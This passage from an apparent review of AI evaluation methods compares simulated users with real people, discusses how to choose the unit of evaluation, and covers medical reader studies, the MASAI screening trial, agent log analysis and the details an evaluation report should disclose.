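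Many participants then failed to use the right suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed, so participants were hardly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios real participants would find hard. In choosing a course of action, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. In naming conditions, the two groups' scores had no clear relation. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so a moderate relation is still possible.

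Simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Repeating a conversation ten times therefore gave little more information than having it once.

The models date from 2024, and the participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. The researchers added the simulated test after registering their plan for the trial, and they tried only one simulated patient, which had not been trained on real patients' behaviour. The scoring also did not penalise wrong conditions, so a simulated patient would have had an advantage if it listed more conditions than people did. Even allowing for these limitations, the simulated results were not a good forecast of what happened with people.

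### Whether rankings survive

A simulated user that makes every system look too good could still rank them correctly. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues can't test this, because people in each study worked with only one agent. Dou and colleagues tested nine assistants. They divided the conversations into 27 groups, each with one assistant and one level of difficulty or type of document, and compared the ratings from simulated and human conversations. The rank correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of a real user, including how long the user's messages were and how they gave feedback.

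These figures are encouraging, but they may be too high. Some of the agreement may come from differences in task difficulty rather than in assistant quality. The profiles also came from the human conversations that the simulator was supposed to predict. If a poor tutor made a student impatient, her profile might describe her as impatient, which would give the simulator a clue about the tutor.

*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models help people manage their emotions. Two simulated users from different companies ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.93). They agreed less with a human ranking (correlations of 0.82 and 0.70), and most of that disagreement concerned a few models. Two simulators can therefore agree because they share a bias.

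*AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulated user's ranking of search systems with one by NIST, the US standards institute, that doesn't come from live users. On twelve systems, the agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two rankings ordered about 11 of the 66 possible pairs differently. The margin of error was wide, from 0.30 to 0.90. On two later collections, the agreement was 0.91, or about three pairs ordered differently.

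*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) offers a general test of whether simulated users' reactions rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions. A model labels each reaction, and an agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session and loses one when the user corrects or rejects it. In the paper's own application, the same model labelled the reactions of both simulated and real users, so a bias in its labels could make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

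### Fitting the simulator to real behaviour

Defenders of simulation can reply that many of these simulators were ordinary assistants told to act like a user, and that a model trained on recorded user behaviour should do better. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered them alone and with one of two models, and the researchers also tested the models alone. They then trained a simulator on the conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and people's accuracy with the model on individual questions.

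| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone did, because it rarely reproduced human mistakes. Training helped a lot, although for Llama the simulator was still only slightly better than testing the model alone. The training and test conversations came from the same study with the same two models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the simulator would predict people's results with a new model.

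Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found a similar advantage when they used simulators to train assistants. An assistant trained with a role-playing model scored higher than the untrained version when tested with that simulator, but real users preferred it only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. With a simulator trained on real conversations, the figure was 58.1%. Testing the first assistant only with its own simulator would have shown an improvement that wasn't reflected in real users' preferences.

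Training a simulator can also bring success rates closer to those with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an average difference of 6.9 points on τ-bench for its trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5, a much larger and newer general model. But training on one kind of conversation may not help with another. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four models trained to imitate users or characters resembled the human customers less than most general-purpose models did. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports mixed results on τ²-bench, where the success rate with people was 61%. With Llama as the base model, a simulator without any information about individual users came closest to this rate.

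Better instructions are not a reliable substitute for training. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall and its success rates moved further from theirs.

Training can also make simulation cheaper. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) estimates that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with its small trained model and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A conversation counts as valid only if the simulated user sticks to the task and sounds natural. Even the trained model fell well short of real users in naturalness.

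### Screening first, then testing with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

The evidence on rankings supports this for discarding clearly weak systems, but not for choosing between two good ones that differ by a few points, since changing the simulated customer alone moved one agent's success rate by almost nine points. Running a second simulator is an easy extra test. If the two disagree, that is a reason to distrust the result, but the *EIBench* correlations show that agreement isn't enough to confirm it.

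Screening can also exaggerate the value of a better model. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b on average, but the gap shrank to 9 points when people consulted the models directly and to 5 when they first tried to answer by themselves. GPT-4o stayed ahead, but a firm that knew how small the difference would be in use might not pay for the larger model.

Simulated patients would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to offer any of the three medical assistants to the public. That decision depends on whether people do better with an assistant than without one. A simulated control group would have to reproduce what people already know, which websites they trust and when they stop searching. Bean and colleagues could measure the combined effect of these only by recruiting real people.

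## Choosing the unit that fits the claim

An evaluator can choose the unit of evaluation by working backwards from the claim. "This assistant makes better tables" and "our reports are reliable when we use this assistant" need different tests, and one can be true without the other. The procedure has five parts:

1. Write down the claim, including who will use the system, for what work, and what the comparison is.
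2. List everything that carries over between steps, such as files, the conversation, the user's beliefs and instructions from earlier sessions.
3. Record which outputs people check in real use and what share of the faults they catch.
4. Take the smallest unit beyond which nothing relevant to the claim carries over.
5. Measure the outcome over that unit, and keep step scores for finding out where the work goes wrong.

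Suppose the transport office wants to claim that its ridership reports are reliable. The unit that fits this claim is the whole report rather than a single step or session, because the table from step 9 stays in the report to the end and Monday's instruction about council figures should still shape Thursday's draft. The unit doesn't need to be longer if the next report starts from a new question and new data. But if the analyst checks less carefully with each report, the evaluator has to follow her over several.

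The third part can change which assistant the office should buy, because reviewers may catch one assistant's errors more easily than another's.

The fourth part calls for evidence as well as judgment. The evaluator can have the assistant do step 10 from a sound state and again from the state its own unchecked work has produced. If the outputs are equally good, step 10 doesn't depend much on earlier errors. But a small test can miss a real difference. If about 80% of the outputs are right, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 100 independent outputs from each starting state, and about 3.5 points with 1,000.

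### Four common claims

| Claim | Unit | Role of the person | Outcome measure | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model is better at this step | One step, from a sound saved state | None during the step; may rate the output | Share of outputs that are right, or a rating | Using the score to predict complete runs |
| This assistant helps people | A whole task, with the assistant or without it at random | Works as usual in both groups | Quality of the finished work and time spent | Testing the assistant alone, or having no comparison group |
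| This workflow is reliable as used | The whole workflow, as a checked run | Checks as often and as carefully as in real use | Share of finished work with a serious fault | Using unusually careful reviewers, or a script that approves everything |
| This work can be automated | The whole unchecked run, as long as in real use | None | Share of finished work that is acceptable without repair | Counting runs in which a person helped |

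The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Suppose an assistant reduces the share of faulty reports from 40% to 25%. It helps, but few offices would call the workflow reliable. A workflow can also be reliable without any help from the assistant.

### Single-line code suggestions

In code completion, an assistant proposes the rest of a line while a programmer types. She sees each suggestion before she accepts it, so check coverage is close to 100%. If she also catches most faults, few carry over to later steps, and a single suggestion can be the unit of evaluation. The evaluator should test the models on programmers' working files, with their half-finished lines and mistakes, because clean, published code is easier input.

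A firm that wants to know which of two models suggests better lines of code can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomly picks the model for each suggestion. Studies of coding assistants have found that acceptance alone is a weak outcome measure, so the firm could also record whether an accepted line is still there an hour later and whether the code passes its tests.

This design also lets the firm check for carry-over. If a programmer accepts a line with the wrong variable, the next suggestion may repeat the mistake. The firm can compare suggestions that follow a line from the first model with suggestions that follow a line from the second. If their quality differs, the firm needs a larger unit, perhaps a whole function. It also needs a larger unit if it changes its claim to "programmers finish sooner", because time saved on one line may be lost later in debugging.

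### Software that helps to read medical images

Non-binding guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends two kinds of test for software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. A *standalone* test measures the software without any clinician, counting how many known abnormalities the software marks and how often it marks something else. A *reader study* measures how well clinicians read images with the software's help. The guidance recommends a standalone test in every submission and a reader study in many, on the grounds that "the reader is an integral part of the diagnostic process".

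FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to run a reader study. Typically, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. If the software's marks are available from the start, each clinician reads the cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that she doesn't remember them. If the software is meant as a second reader, she can read each case alone and look at the marks immediately afterwards. The second method reduces variation between sessions, but it gives her extra time with each case, which may make the software look more helpful than it is.

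Reader studies also differ from ordinary practice. The image set often contains far more disease than clinicians normally see, and they may read differently once they notice. They also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

A claim about a programme of screening (routine breast X-rays) needs a larger unit. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

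In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The trial therefore tested a particular division of labour, and its main results can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the decision support.

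The trial followed the women after screening to count *interval cancers*. Gommers and colleagues define these as breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives these results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
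|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The image-reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the usual rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

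Following a woman until her next screening round captures most of the later effects of reading her images, but not changes in the radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of skill from relying on the software would affect both and might not show up in the comparison. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to randomise clinics and later test their radiologists without the software.

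MASAI also can't support a claim that software could read the images alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence for replacing radiologists. Other parts of medicine have suitable tests of automation claims. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. No specialist checked its readings on the spot, which was correct because the claim was about the system working alone. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

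### Editing a long document

In the third case, the analyst gives the assistant a finished 60-page report and a list of 20 changes, then reads the result once. Each edit starts from the file the previous edit produced, so all 20 form one unchecked segment. The models tested on DELEGATE-52 lost a lot of content in this arrangement. The unit to evaluate is all 20 edits plus the final check.

The evaluator has to score whether the assistant made the requested changes and whether it left everything else intact. A program can help by listing all changes outside the passages the analyst wanted to edit.

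The whole document would still be the right unit even if the analyst looked at the result of each edit before requesting the next. She would probably read only the passage she had asked to change, because checking everything would mean reading 60 pages 20 times. Damage elsewhere would stay in the file.

Scoring part of the text isn't enough either. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, used language models to judge the reports of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent. To save money, they first showed the judges only the beginning and end of long answers, about 6% of a typical in-depth report. Of 20 such reports, 18 passed a check for contradictions. When the judges read the full text, only one passed. Ren and Ahn haven't compared these verdicts with human judgments, so some of the contradictions may not be real. Still, a judge that sees only the beginning and end of a report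 can't find a contradiction between two chapters in the middle.

The evaluator can estimate how many documents will go out with a serious fault without having analysts read the result of every run. In an invented example, 30% of unchecked runs leave one serious fault in the document, and analysts catch 60% of such faults in a separate test, so about 12% of documents will go out with a fault. The calculation works only if the faults in the separate test are as hard to spot as the assistant's own. If documents contain several faults, the share that go out with at least one will be higher.

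### One product, four units

Ren and Ahn also scored SharpInsight at four levels: a single call to a model or tool, a turn, a session, and a user over time. After removing test accounts and other artificial traffic, they had 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users. The agent failed to deliver an answer in 3.6% of turns. These failures affected 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users.

An engineer who wants to know how often the software breaks needs the first figure, and a manager who wants to know how many customers have encountered a failure needs the last. It is hard to calculate one from the other. If every user had taken the average of 7.5 turns and failures were independent, about 24% of users would have encountered one. The real share was less than half of that, because turns or failures were concentrated among fewer users. All three rates may be too low, since the detection rules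 found only about a third of the failures that the judge models identified.

Some effects appeared only when the unit spanned more than one session. After a session that ended in failure, users repeated the earlier request in their next session in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a successful session.

Ren and Ahn propose to compare each new version of an agent with the old one before release. To test this method for false alarms, they split the existing users at random into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves used the same agent, but a test that treated turns as independent found at least one difference in 98% of the splits. The cause is the design effect, since one user's turns resemble one another. A test that allowed for this, with thresholds calibrated on the same data, gave a false alarm in 4.5% of splits. It was also less sensitive, and needed a rise of 3.2 percentage points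 in the failure rate, almost doubling it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The method has not yet guided a real release. Ren and Ahn tested the comparison only on old logs with planted defects, and users haven't yet received their proposed fixes. The main study also covers only one agent, which their own team runs. They call the method "closed-loop" because its results lead to changes in both the agent and the evaluation. This is a different meaning from the closed loop of a checked or unchecked run.

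### Testing the human check itself

Organisations often treat human review as proof that a workflow is safe. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treat it as a safeguard that needs its own test. They first calculate a risk score that gives no credit for human review:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient.

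The score is A, the agent's level of autonomy from 1 to 10, times three multipliers. These are larger if mistakes are hard to undo, the agent's work is hard to inspect and patients could suffer. For a system that compares designs for a clinical trial, the score is 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30, which counts as "very high". People have to approve the system's assumptions and the final design, but these approvals don't lower the score. The organisation considers them afterwards, when it assesses the remaining risk.

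According to Burugupalli and colleagues, oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. In one of their examples, an agent ranks hospitals as possible sites for a trial, but one component fails to pass on the hospitals' current capacity. The ranking can still look plausible, so a reviewer who sees only the ranking has almost no chance of noticing the omission. If she inspected every ranking, check coverage would be 100%, but the catch rate for this fault would be close to zero. An evaluator could test this by planting omissions.

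VITAL is still unproven as a way to validate systems. Its multipliers are illustrative, and when Burugupalli and colleagues tried a set with smaller differences, three of their four example systems dropped to a lower risk category. They plan a 12-to-18-month study of three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA to check whether independent assessors assign the same categories and how many known failures the validation detects. Most of the researchers work for those two companies or for NVIDIA, so a test by an outside organisation would be more convincing.

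### What a report has to disclose

A success rate of 90% can describe very different results. To make a score interpretable, an evaluation report should give the following details:

- **Source of the history:** Did each step start from a reference, from work that people had corrected, or from the AI system's own earlier outputs? If the evaluator restored a saved state, did this include the files as well as the conversation?
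- **Run length:** How many steps did each run contain, what counted as a step, and how many steps lay between checks?
- **Check coverage:** What share of outputs did people inspect, and how did they choose them?
- **Catch rate:** What share of faults did reviewers notice and repair, with which assistant, and how often did they reject sound work? If nobody measured this, the report should state that.
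- **The user:** Did professionals, paid volunteers, a script or a language model play this role? For a model, the report should name the version and describe its instructions.
- **Human corrections:** Did work that a person had repaired count as a success, a failure or a separate category, and did the evaluator include the time that repairs took?

Counting human repairs as successes can by itself change the headline figure. Suppose an assistant writes 60 of 100 reports correctly, an analyst repairs 30 more, and 10 remain faulty. The success rate is 60% for the assistant and 90% for the workflow. An evaluation that gives both figures lets readers use the one that fits their claim.

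### When models change faster than trials

One objection to trials of whole workflows is that they are slow and expensive, while companies replace their models every few months. For example, MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and the manufacturer has since released version 2.1. MASAI measured interval cancers, which can take two years to appear, so no trial could have measured them much faster.

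*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on old images. The newer one gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did not improve on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). In MASAI's workflow, the newer version would send more of the screen-detected cancers to two radiologists, which is reassuring, but the comparison can't show how radiologists would respond to its scores.

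An evaluator can often repeat only part of the work, depending on what has changed:

| What has changed | What the evaluator can reuse | What the evaluator has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which makes the same kinds of error | Trial design, scoring rules, catch rate | Step scores and unchecked runs |
| The model, which makes new kinds of error | Trial design, scoring rules | Step scores, unchecked runs and the catch rate; the whole trial if people catch fewer faults or the stakes are high |
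| The person's role, such as fewer checks or a new display | Step scores; unchecked runs of the same length | The catch rate and the trial of the whole workflow |
| The kind of work or user | Trial design and software | All measurements |

The FDA uses similar reasoning. The maker of a changed device may not need a new reader study if it tests the old and new versions on the same images. The new version has to find more abnormalities without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without missing more. Its marks also have to be in roughly the same places as the old version's, because two versions with equal accuracy can mark different structures, and clinicians may respond to them differently. For the same reason, the transport office could reuse an old catch rate only if the new assistant's errors resembled the old one's.

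Developers who reuse test material can gradually adapt a system to the test, even without meaning to. FDA therefore prefers new cases whenever the software has had further training. A company that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one and withhold the individual results from its developers. It should also recruit new readers for each study. If only the appearance of the marks has changed, a study with new readers may be able to reuse the old cases.

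Comparing people who use the new assistant with last year's group who worked without one saves effort, but the people, tasks or scoring may have changed since then. The FDA warns that such indirect comparisons can be extremely difficult to interpret. A firm can avoid the problem by continuing to assign a small random share of tasks to people working without the assistant. This gives it a current comparison group for each new version, although detecting a modest effect with a small group may take months.
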